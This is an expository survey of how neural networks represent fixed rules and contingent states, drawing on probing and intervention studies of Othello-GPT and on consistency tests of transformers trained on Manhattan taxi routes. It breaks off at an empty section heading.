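# What AI models treat as fixed and what they treat as contingent: evidence from behaviour and from interpretability

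## What it means for a model to treat a regularity as fixed

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the network makes predictions about examples, and an algorithm shifts the numbers towards values that would have made the predictions better. Such networks now predict text, video frames, game moves and the motion of planets. Researchers disagree about what the networks learn during training, and much of the disagreement involves the term "world model". In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and use them to simulate events before they happen. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, begins its history of the term with him.

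That team sees no consensus on what a world model is. For most purposes, it can be defined broadly as whatever in a trained system represents the states of its domain and the rules by which those states change. A state is the set of facts about a situation that determines everything that can follow from it. In draughts, the state is the position on the board and whose turn it is. For a falling cup, it is roughly the cup's position and speed and whatever lies underneath. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require less in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. They count a network as containing a world model if some simple function can read the current state off the network's internals, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. So a claim that a network "has a world model" may be about states alone or about the rules as well.

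### Falling cups and blue cups

Suppose a network trains on thousands of kitchen videos in which every dropped cup falls and every cup is blue. The data support both regularities equally, since neither has an exception. But people treat them differently. Someone who sees a red cup for the first time gives up the belief about colour and still expects the cup to fall when dropped.

A regularity is fixed for a model if the model keeps applying it when circumstances change, and contingent if the model treats it as something that could have been otherwise. Both terms describe the model, which can treat as fixed what is contingent in the world, or the reverse. For example, a badly trained network that treats "only blue things fall" as fixed might generate a video in which a red cup turns blue as it falls, or one in which the cup hangs in the air.

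What a model holds fixed also limits the questions it can answer. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a series of increasingly capable models, which she credits to Jacob Andreas of MIT. A lookup table returns only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows how their relative positions change. Only a simulator that includes forces can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The orrery's orbits are fixed because the builder cut them into the gears, while the simulator holds the law of gravity fixed and makes the orbits contingent on the masses.

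### Two senses of invariance

"Invariance" means sameness under change, and researchers use the word for two things that are easy to run together.

One kind of regularity is symmetry, where the answer should stay the same when the input is transformed. A dropped cup falls whether it is filmed in a mirror or under a yellow lamp, so a model should predict the fall in either case. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe an example in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. One pattern of internal activity responds to the Golden Gate Bridge whether the input is a photograph or a description in English or another language.

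The other sense comes from the philosophy of science and concerns relations between variables. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalisation invariant if it relates changes in one variable to changes in another and would still hold under an intervention. An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they are. Woodward requires that it be wholly responsible for the change in that variable, affect the outcome only through that variable, and be uncorrelated with other causes of the outcome. A drug trial breaks the second condition if patients learn that they received the drug and their raised hopes help them recover.

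His example of a relation that fails is the barometer. Low atmospheric pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings, so the reading predicts storms very well. But if an experimenter sets the reading with a random number generator and drives a nail through the dial to hold it there, the correlation disappears.

On Woodward's account, invariance comes in degrees, and a relation can be invariant within a certain domain but have exceptions outside it. For example, a dropped cup falls regardless of which cup it is, whose hand drops it or which kitchen it is in, but it does not fall aboard an orbiting space station. A model that predicted a fall there would be treating the regularity as fixed over too wide a range.

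In practice, a model can treat a regularity as fixed in one sense but not the other. A network could recognise a cup from every angle and still be unable to predict what happens when someone lets go of it. Passing a symmetry test shows which differences the model disregards, but is weak evidence of how it handles the differences that matter.

### What one can ask: observation, intervention, counterfactual

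Invented numbers for the barometer example illustrate a distinction that recurs in nearly all the experiments. Suppose pressure is low on three days in ten, low pressure always causes both a storm and a low reading, and neither occurs when pressure is high.

- Observation: the needle reads high today. How likely is a storm? The probability is 0, because a high reading means high pressure.
- Intervention: somebody picks a day at random and nails the needle to "high". Now the probability of a storm is 0.3, because the nail does nothing to the pressure.
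- Counterfactual: yesterday the needle read low and a storm came. Would the storm have come if somebody had nailed the needle to "high"? The probability is 1. Yesterday's reading reveals that the pressure was low, and the nail would have left it low.

A counterfactual query asks what would have happened in this very case had something been different. Answering it takes more work than answering the other queries because it requires inferring the state of the case from what actually happened, changing one thing, and running the rules forward from there. A model that skips the inference about yesterday will answer 0.3, and a model that has learned only the correlation will answer 0, so a wrong answer helps identify the model's mistake.

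Counterfactuals are also harder to check. As Woodward notes of the drug trial, nobody can both give a patient the treatment and withhold it, so experimenters compare groups instead. A proof discussed later, with learned simulators, shows that in some settings the data do not determine the counterfactual answer at all.

Counterfactual queries differ from out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind absent from, or very rare in, the training data. "Would this cup have broken if it had landed on the rug?" is counterfactual, but the training videos may contain many cups landing on rugs. "What will this cup do on the Moon?" is a plain prediction question about something the network has probably never encountered. A query can also be both, such as "What would yesterday's cup have done under lunar gravity?" If a model fails on that one, we can't tell from the failure alone whether the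 cause was the unfamiliar setting or the counterfactual reasoning.

### How researchers get the evidence

A behavioural test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Mitchell describes a system that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bats a ball at bricks. The system seemed to play well, but its performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels. What it had learned depended on the paddle's height on the screen. In another kind of behavioural test, researchers train the model further on a few new examples and check which rule it adopts.

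The other methods examine a network's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the network processes an input. A probe is a small predictor trained to read a given quantity from these activations. To look for the height of the cup, a researcher would collect the activations for many video clips, label each clip with the true height, train the probe on most of the clips and test it on the rest. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations and *w* and *b* are learned in training. In a well-known later case, researchers used probes to look for a representation of the Othello board inside a model trained only on game moves.

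In an activation intervention, researchers change a model's internal activations and observe how its output changes. Li and colleagues describe an early example from Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

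A more refined version is activation patching, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains with capital cities. The researcher gives a language model the words "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin". The researcher then repeats the German run but replaces one component's activations with the stored French ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that helps to produce the answer. By repeating the swap for many components, the researcher can find where in the network the answer is produced.

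### Readable does not mean used

A probe with high accuracy looks like proof that the model works with the quantity in question. Often it isn't, for two separate reasons.

The probe may have done the learning itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a language model of the time. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear one, though they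 were almost equally accurate on the real tags. Even the linear probe evidently memorised many of the random tags.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the check to probes that predict whether patching in an internal state will succeed. States from early in the model's chain of reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and the probes still outperform this control.

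A selective probe can still find information that has no effect on the model's output. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Li and colleagues give a formal version in which the activations split into two parts, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂. *Z*₁ contains a perfect world model, but the rest of the network takes input only from *Z*₂. Probes on *Z*₁ will succeed even though the network's output doesn't depend on the information they find.

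This happens in real networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, because it never varied. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with roughly 78–83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and were about as accurate on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the models started with. Without those, accuracy fell to 61–63%, still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, the researchers scattered a meaningless letter at random through the training strings, and probes could detect that too.

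*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a language model gave the wrong answer, a linear probe on its final layer found the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

A network can also use information that probes read poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count black shapes. Probes read the count poorly in the middle layers. Yet when Huang and Chang took the activations for one shape in a two-shape picture and patched them into a picture where the same shape stood alone, the network's answer changed from one to two. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from the parts of the network that correspond to individual shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching those parts had no effect. These results show that the two measures can diverge, but they come from one small network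 and synthetic pictures, with only 20 image pairs used for patching, so they are little evidence of how often this happens.

The same experiment shows that patching has a weakness too. When the source picture held three shapes and the target one, patching in that one shape's activations raised the answer to two and never to three. The activations clearly influenced the count, but this result does not justify saying that they represented it. Strong interventions are also doubtful evidence because they can put the model in a state that does not arise in ordinary operation. To make Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, experimenters forced the bridge pattern to ten times its normal maximum. Millière and Buckner therefore ask for more than a change in output. They say the activations should carry the information and affect behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the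 model should be capable of getting the feature wrong.

### Same answers, different models

Even thorough behavioural tests may not show whether a system has a model of its domain. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

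In practice, tests cover only some inputs. Every cup in the kitchen videos is blue, so a network that has learned that dropped cups fall and one that has learned that dropped blue things fall will agree on every clip, including any held back for testing. We can't infer from this agreement what either network would do with a red cup. Mitchell describes a similar real case, an image classifier for skin lesions that did well on photographs like those it had trained on. In those photographs, rulers appeared more often next to malignant lesions, and the network had become more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Testing it on photographs in which rulers were not more common next to malignant lesions would have exposed the problem, but testing it on more photographs from the same source would not.

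Behavioural tests therefore work best when they separate features that occurred together in training, but someone has to think of which features to separate. Examining a model's internals can suggest candidates, though these findings also have a limited range. Li and colleagues allow for "local" world models, which explain a network's output in one domain and perhaps nowhere else, and they suspect that general-purpose systems contain at most local models.

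For each experiment, the question is what evidence would show that a model holds a regularity fixed, and over what range of changes. If a model predicts that a dropped cup will crash, good evidence would include its predictions for red cups, tilted cameras and a hand that catches the cup halfway down. It would also help to find something in the activations that tracks the cup's height, and to show that increasing it makes the model predict a later crash.

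## Othello: the board state in a model trained on game moves

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. Black moves first. A player may put a disc on an empty square only if it traps at least one enemy disc, in a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no such move passes.

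Othello has a legality rule, which determines where the player to move may go on the current board, and an update rule, which determines how a move changes the board. The board is hard to follow from a list of moves alone because a disc can change colour many times after it is placed.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of Othello moves. The network, Othello-GPT, is a small eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square that starts out empty. Nothing in the input indicates that there is a board, that C4 is next to C5 or that discs have colours. They trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Because the moves were random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

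On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of the tree of possible games.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, compared with 27–29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer did far better, and their error rate fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer.

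In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell objects that the nonlinear probe may itself have learned to work out the board from a compressed record of the moves. The untrained network partly answers this objection. Its activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet nonlinear probes on them got about 26% of squares wrong. Training evidently made the board easier to compute, but the probe results alone don't rule out that it did so by producing a tidier record of the moves.

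### Flipping one disc

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. One trial goes as follows:

1. The network processes the first part of a game, and the probes read a board *B* from the activations at the last move.
2. The experimenter picks one disc and changes its colour, which defines a target board *B*′ that differs from *B* on that square alone.
3. Starting at the fourth layer, an algorithm adjusts the activations *x* at the last move so that the probe reads *B*′. Each adjustment is *x*′ = *x* − *α*·∂*L*/∂*x*, where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from *B*′ and *α* sets the size of the step. The weights of the probe and the network stay as they were.
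4. The next layer computes its output. This partly undoes the edit, because the layer also draws on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original game. The algorithm therefore repeats the adjustment at every layer up to the last.
5. The experimenter takes the network's top *N* predictions, where *N* is the number of legal moves on *B*′, and counts the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that are missing.

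For example, suppose Black opens with E3, which turns the white disc on E4 black. White can now reply at D3, F3 or F5. If an edit turns E4 white again, the model should stop predicting F3 and start predicting C4, E2 and E6. No game can reach this edited board, because it has three black discs and two white, and after one move there are always four black and one white.

Li and colleagues edited the network's activations to represent a different board, in 1,000 trials with boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 with boards that it can't. After the edit, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors per trial on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Without the edit, they averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the same boards.

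The unreachable boards are the more important half of the test. On a reachable board, a network could do well by storing which moves tend to be legal in similar positions. No training game contained an unreachable board, so the network has no stored position to retrieve. To succeed, it has to treat the position as contingent and the legality rule as fixed. The result also largely answers Mitchell's worry about the probes. No sequence of legal moves leads to these boards, so an edit that only altered a record of the moves could not have produced the right answers.

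Li and colleagues also mapped which squares a prediction depended on, by flipping each disc in turn and recording how the probability of a given move changed. For the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. When a move trapped discs along two lines, changing one line did not remove the prediction, which is correct because one line is enough to make a move legal. The predictions of a version trained on human championship games also depended on many other squares, presumably because experts' moves follow strategy as well as the rules.

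### Mine and yours

Linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network but labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

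If we swap the colour of every disc and whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same. The new labels, "mine" and "yours", also stay the same, so a network that encodes discs this way can use one version of the legality rule for both players, while a network that encoded black and white would need a version for each.

The same symmetry explains the earlier failure. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. No weighted sum can combine two facts in that way. A linear probe can still detect whether a square is empty. If it got every empty square right and guessed the colour of the rest, it would score around 75%, since about half the squares are empty on average.

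Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". A probe can thus fail because of the categories the experimenter chose, which is why Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

Their labels also made the intervention much simpler. It needs no repeated adjustment, only one addition at each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + *α*·*w*

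Here *w* is the direction in the activations that the linear probe associates with the desired state of the square ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), and *α* sets the size of the edit. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per trial, compared with 2.723 without an edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. Mitchell reports that she and several collaborators tried and failed to disprove these claims.

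A later test suggests that the network has only one linear representation of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed the probe directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained new linear probes on what remained. The new probes did no better than chance.

### Where the edits work

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time instead of many. They took a point in a game where two moves were available, ran their network on one move, and changed the activations to match the board that the other would have produced. If the network uses the board at that layer, its predictions should then resemble those for the other move. The edits had this effect mostly in the middle layers and early in the game.

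Edits at the last two layers had no effect, even though linear probes there were 99.5% accurate. Too little computation probably remains after those layers to turn a new board into new moves, as Li and colleagues had suggested about their own late edits. A single-layer version is a clearer case of information that is readable but unused. It predicted legal moves about 95% of the time and linear probes could read the board from it, but Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the board representation did not change its predictions as the rules require.

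The late game is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often has all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. Simpler cues may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and most of those are more likely to be legal. But edits across all layers still worked after move 30, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The board therefore still affects late predictions, and the weak late-game results of Hazineh and colleagues may come partly from editing only one layer.

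### One rule or a thousand

A network can apply a rule correctly without containing anything like the rule as a person would state it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found that Othello-GPT computes the board and the legal moves using many separate rules that each concern a small part of the board. Under one of these rules, if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 count as "theirs". This gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it.

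The network seems to work out which moves are legal in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty corner followed by two enemy discs and one of the player's own. For 75.2% of them, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in the later layers that detects the pattern, or a small group of patterns containing it, almost without error. They thought the network was most likely a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains one compact algorithm.

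This limits what the unreachable boards can establish. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines running out from its square, and changing one disc can produce a board that no game reaches while every line on it remains familiar from training. A network with a detector for each of the 1,036 patterns would pass the test. The edits therefore show only that the legality rule holds for new combinations of familiar lines, not for every possible board. The local rules also do not use the fact that trapping works the same way everywhere on the board. The network has separate neurons for separate squares, and Mitchell doubts that such a collection could easily be adapted to a ten-by-ten board.

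The architecture may leave the model little alternative to local heuristics. A person would update the board move by move, but a transformer with eight layers can't run through up to 60 updates in sequence. One commenter on the heuristics post argued that once a layer has computed the board at one move, that same layer can't use the result to compute the board at the next. Another pointed out that even a short program would look like a mass of unrelated local tests if its checks ran in parallel. So the absence of a visible board-updating procedure is weaker evidence against a compact model than it may seem.

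In 2025, Singh and colleagues automated the search for local rules by fitting a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers switched off those tied to one pattern. For moves outside the central sixteen squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different line did. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But in most positions the move kept a much larger share of its probability, so other mechanisms must support the same predictions.

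### When the rules can vary too

In the experiments described so far, the position varied during training but the rules did not, so nothing in training required the network to represent the rules as something that could change. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers of the same size on equal mixtures of two games with different rules.

One variant, NoMidFlip, keeps Othello's standard rule for which moves are legal but flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. If Black traps three white discs, the middle one stays white. The game is identical to standard Othello until a player traps three or more discs in a line. After that, the same moves may still be legal in both games but lead to different boards, and the network has to predict the next move without being told which game is being played.

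The networks used largely the same internal representation of the board for both games. Chawla and colleagues could edit the board in one game with probes trained on the other nearly as well as with probes trained on the same game. The encodings differed mainly on the squares where the two update rules were likely to disagree. A small group of components in layers 4 and 5 then computed which game the moves fitted.

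Chawla and colleagues tested this group on lists of moves that fit both games. Before the intervention, 0.48 of the probability on next moves legal in only one of the games went to moves legal in standard Othello. Pushing the components towards standard Othello raised this share to 0.68, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip cut it to 0.01. The same treatment of a comparison component in layer 5 left the share unchanged. This network treats the update rule as contingent, and experimenters can change which rule it applies without changing the moves it receives.

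A second variant, DelFlank, differs more. A player may move next to any disc of their own, and trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. Out of 20 million DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19,500 to remain ambiguous, meaning they could also be standard Othello games, at move 5 and about 19 at move 10. Longer ambiguous move lists are therefore out of distribution for DelFlank, even though its rules allow them. On ambiguous lists, probes at layer 5 read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. An edit at layer 2 raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77.4%, whereas the NoMidFlip networks had responded to edits in the middle layers.

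The network thus kept both sets of rules available when its training games often left it unclear which set applied, and largely dropped one set when they rarely did. These results come from small networks, each trained on an equal mixture of two games, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to a language model trained on thousands of overlapping rule systems in unequal amounts.

Another experiment used two games with the same rules but scrambled tokens, so that the same square had a different name in each. The two sets of probe directions looked unrelated at first, but a single rotation per layer brought their similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The encoding of the board therefore depends little on the names of the squares.

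### Does "world model" claim too much?

Researchers draw conclusions of different strength from these results. Chawla and colleagues use "world model" for an internal representation from which the hidden state can be reconstructed, and they distinguish this from an explicit model of how states change. Beckmann and Queloz likewise credit Othello-GPT with an internal representation of the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence for this at three levels: the model predicts legal moves, the board can be read from its internal activations, and editing the board representation changes its predictions. This is unusually strong evidence for a claim about states. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and holds that the network can also learn a hidden model of the game's rules.

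The evidence for a legality rule is good within familiar lines of play, but the evidence for an update rule is thinner. Probes recover the correct board in new games, so the network computes the results of real sequences of moves. However, the interventions on single discs edit the board at the last move and test only which moves are legal next, not which discs flip when a further move is played on the edited board. The commenter's point about architecture gives some reason to expect the network to have trouble with that further move, because it computes each board from the list of moves and can't simply start from the finished board of the previous move.

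In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and asked them for two consecutive moves instead of one. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% on single moves, but between 2.8% and 6.2% on two moves. If the second move were no harder than the first, the two-move error rate would be expected to be about 0.2% at most. The gap suggests that the models have difficulty taking their own last move into account, though the unfamiliar format may also contribute.

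Yuan and Søgaard still consider their results much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, because different models learned features so similar that a linear map could align them. This similarity makes the board representation less likely to be an artefact of one network or one probe. The interventions remain better evidence that the models use these features, since the alignment doesn't show that.

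Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, object that a decoded board does not include the mechanism that generates the moves. They tried to recover that mechanism as a graph of which moves made which later moves possible, using the network's attention weights, which determine how much each move draws on earlier ones. They then tested a network trained on games that people played to win on random legal games, which were out of distribution. The network tended to predict legal moves where the weights encoded such a graph with high confidence, and where it predicted illegal moves it also failed to capture a graph. This correlation links an internal measurement to success on unfamiliar games, but it does not show whether the graph produces the legal moves or whether the graph and the predictions both get worse on harder games.

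Two other approaches test whether a network's behaviour fits a single underlying state. The discussion of planetary orbits covers fine-tuning Othello models on new tasks, and the discussion of taxi routes covers checking outputs for consistency. Neither replaces the missing intervention on the update rule. An experimenter could flip one disc in the network's internal board state, feed in a move that traps it, and read the board again to see whether the disc had flipped back.

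## Manhattan taxi routes: testing for a consistent street map

Researchers can test a network for a world model without examining its internals, by checking whether its outputs all fit one underlying world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on street directions. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments, counting each direction of a two-way street separately, and trained transformers to predict the next turn of a ride. The model receives an origin, a destination and the turns so far, with each turn given as a compass direction such as north or south-west, but no map.

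They built three training sets:

- Shortest paths: 2.9 million rides that join real taxi pick-ups and drop-offs from 2014 by the shortest route.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million rides between such points, with the shortest route recomputed under 50 random patterns of artificial traffic.
- Random walks: 91 million rides that start at a random intersection and take a random street at each step.

The taxi records give only the start and end of each trip, so none of the three sets contains the routes drivers took. The researchers built efficient driving into the first two sets, but the streets are the same in all three.

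The usual test checks whether a model's top prediction is a legal turn, meaning that a street leaves the current intersection in that direction. All three models passed nearly 100% of the time. The shortest-paths model also found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

### Why a legal next turn proves little

Vafa and colleagues show the weakness of this test with a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column stays legal until it fills up. A model can therefore score nearly perfectly without having the rules nearly right, although a perfect score on every possible history would prove that it has them right.

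A better test follows from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages. For a world with finitely many states, it implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. In the taxi world, the state is the current intersection together with the destination, because a ride may end only at its destination. If two rides have reached different states, some list of turns is legal after only one of them, but that list may be several turns long, in which case testing only the next turn will miss the difference.

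### Two failures on a map of four junctions

A small example is a square with junctions A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) and D (bottom right). Two-way streets join A to B, B to D and D to C, and there is no street between A and C. For simplicity, the example ignores destinations.

Suppose one taxi goes east from A and another goes north from D, and both arrive at B, where going west or south is legal. A model trained on drivers who never double back might accept only south after the first ride and only west after the second. This is a compression failure because the model treats one junction as two, having learned the drivers' habit as part of the map.

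The only legal turn from either A or C is east, so a model that confuses the two junctions still gets the next turn right. But "east, south" is legal only from A, because going east from C leads to D, and no street runs south from there. Accepting that route from both junctions is a distinction failure.

A trained network gives almost every continuation some probability, so to measure these failures, Vafa and colleagues needed a rule for which continuations the model accepts. They counted a continuation as accepted only if every token in it had a probability above a threshold *ε*, set at 0.01.

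The compression test uses a randomly chosen state and two routes of equal length that lead to it. The model generates 30 continuations of the first route, and the pair passes only if the model accepts all 30 after the second route. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

For distinction, they pick routes *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to different states *q*₁ and *q*₂. Let *B* be the set of minimal continuations that are legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂, where "minimal" means that the two states differ only at the last step. Let *B*ₘ be the corresponding set for the model, the minimal continuations it accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂. Then:

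- recall = the share of *B* that the model accepts after *s*₁ and rejects after *s*₂
- precision = the share of *B*ₘ that is really legal from *q*₁ and illegal from *q*₂

In the four-junction example, *B* for A and C includes "east, south", and a model that confuses the two junctions has a recall of zero.

### Scores, detours and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues also tested the models with detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still allowed the ride to reach its destination within the length limit. The last two columns give the share of rides that were still valid.

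| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The two models trained on efficient routes do badly on everything except the usual test. A 1% chance of a detour at each step cut the shortest-paths model's share of valid rides from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails half the compression pairs. It passes all of them when continuations are limited to a single turn, so the failures arise later in the route. It also handles most detours, though its share of valid rides fell to 51% when the experimenters forced its least likely legal turn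 three times out of four.

Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes between 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. Their algorithm uses real streets wherever the model's turns are legal. When the model takes a turn that does not exist, the algorithm adds a false street, up to half a mile long, and chooses the end point that fits as many later turns as possible. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that head east, and others that could only be flyovers. As a control, the researchers relabelled random turns in correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

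### Separating streets from habits

In the two efficient training sets, a turn can be missing either because there is no street or because the street leads the wrong way. Training rewards the model for giving the turn a low probability in both cases, so it does little to teach the model the difference. A random walk eventually takes every street, whatever the destination, so a turn that never appears at an intersection almost certainly does not exist. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) make the same point about chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, where a model trained on strong games can't distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

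The amount of training data does not explain the difference well. The noisy set has ten times as many rides as the plain one, yet the model trained on it did no better, presumably because every route was still efficient for some pattern of traffic. The noisy and random-walk models were also the same size, and the noisy one processed more training text because it went through its smaller dataset five times. However, the random walks start evenly from all over the map, while taxi trips cluster in busy areas, so more even coverage may also have helped. Similarly, the Othello model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

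Still, random data are not always better. Balogh and Jelasity tested their chess models against an opponent that made random legal moves. A model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67.3% of its games, compared with 10.7% for a model trained on 16 million human games from a public website. The datasets differ in size, but such a large gap suggests that ordinary human games contain enough bad moves for a model to learn much of the difference between bad moves and illegal ones. To learn which regularities are fixed, a model probably needs data that often break the contingent ones, but those data don't have to be random.

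### How strict should the test be?

Balogh and Jelasity object that the threshold *ε* is ad hoc, and the random-walk model's scores depend heavily on it. At *ε* = 0.0001, its compression rises to 0.79 while its distinction scores stay at 1.00 and 0.97, which looks much more coherent than the headline figures. Lowering *ε* further to 0.000001 raises compression to 0.99, but the model then accepts so much that its distinction recall drops to 0.11.

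Compression is also a strict test, because a pair fails if the model rejects even one token in any of the 30 continuations. Suppose each continuation has 50 turns and the model wrongly rejects one turn in 2,000, independently. The pair then has a 0.9995¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 47% chance of passing, close to the random-walk model's actual score. A model that is almost always consistent from one turn to the next could therefore score 0.50.

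The low distinction recall of the models trained on shortest paths is partly a result of their training data. A model that predicted this data perfectly would give inefficient turns almost no probability, and would therefore reject many continuations that the map allows. The detour results are better evidence that these models lack a consistent street map, because they do not depend on a threshold and a model can pass by taking any legal route to the destination.

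The method also works only when the true states are known and finite in number, which Vafa and colleagues name as their main limitation. They tested large language models on a seating puzzle with three people and three seats, which is small enough to list every state. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two different lists of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently across the two lists in only 21% of cases.

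Balogh and Jelasity avoid some of these requirements. They need only a list of the legal moves after any history, and they search for opponent moves that provoke an illegal reply. Each of their 24 chess models made at least one illegal move. Vafa and colleagues also require a model to recognise every legal move. Balogh and Jelasity don't test this because learning theory rules out full recovery from samples.

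Nobody can list the states of a conversation, so Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, in *PRAGWORLD*, make small edits to a dialogue instead. Some edits should change the answer to a yes-or-no question, which roughly corresponds to distinction, and others should leave it unchanged, which roughly corresponds to compression. No model answered correctly on both the original and every edited version for more than 49% of the hand-edited dialogues.

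### Wrong map or wrong position?

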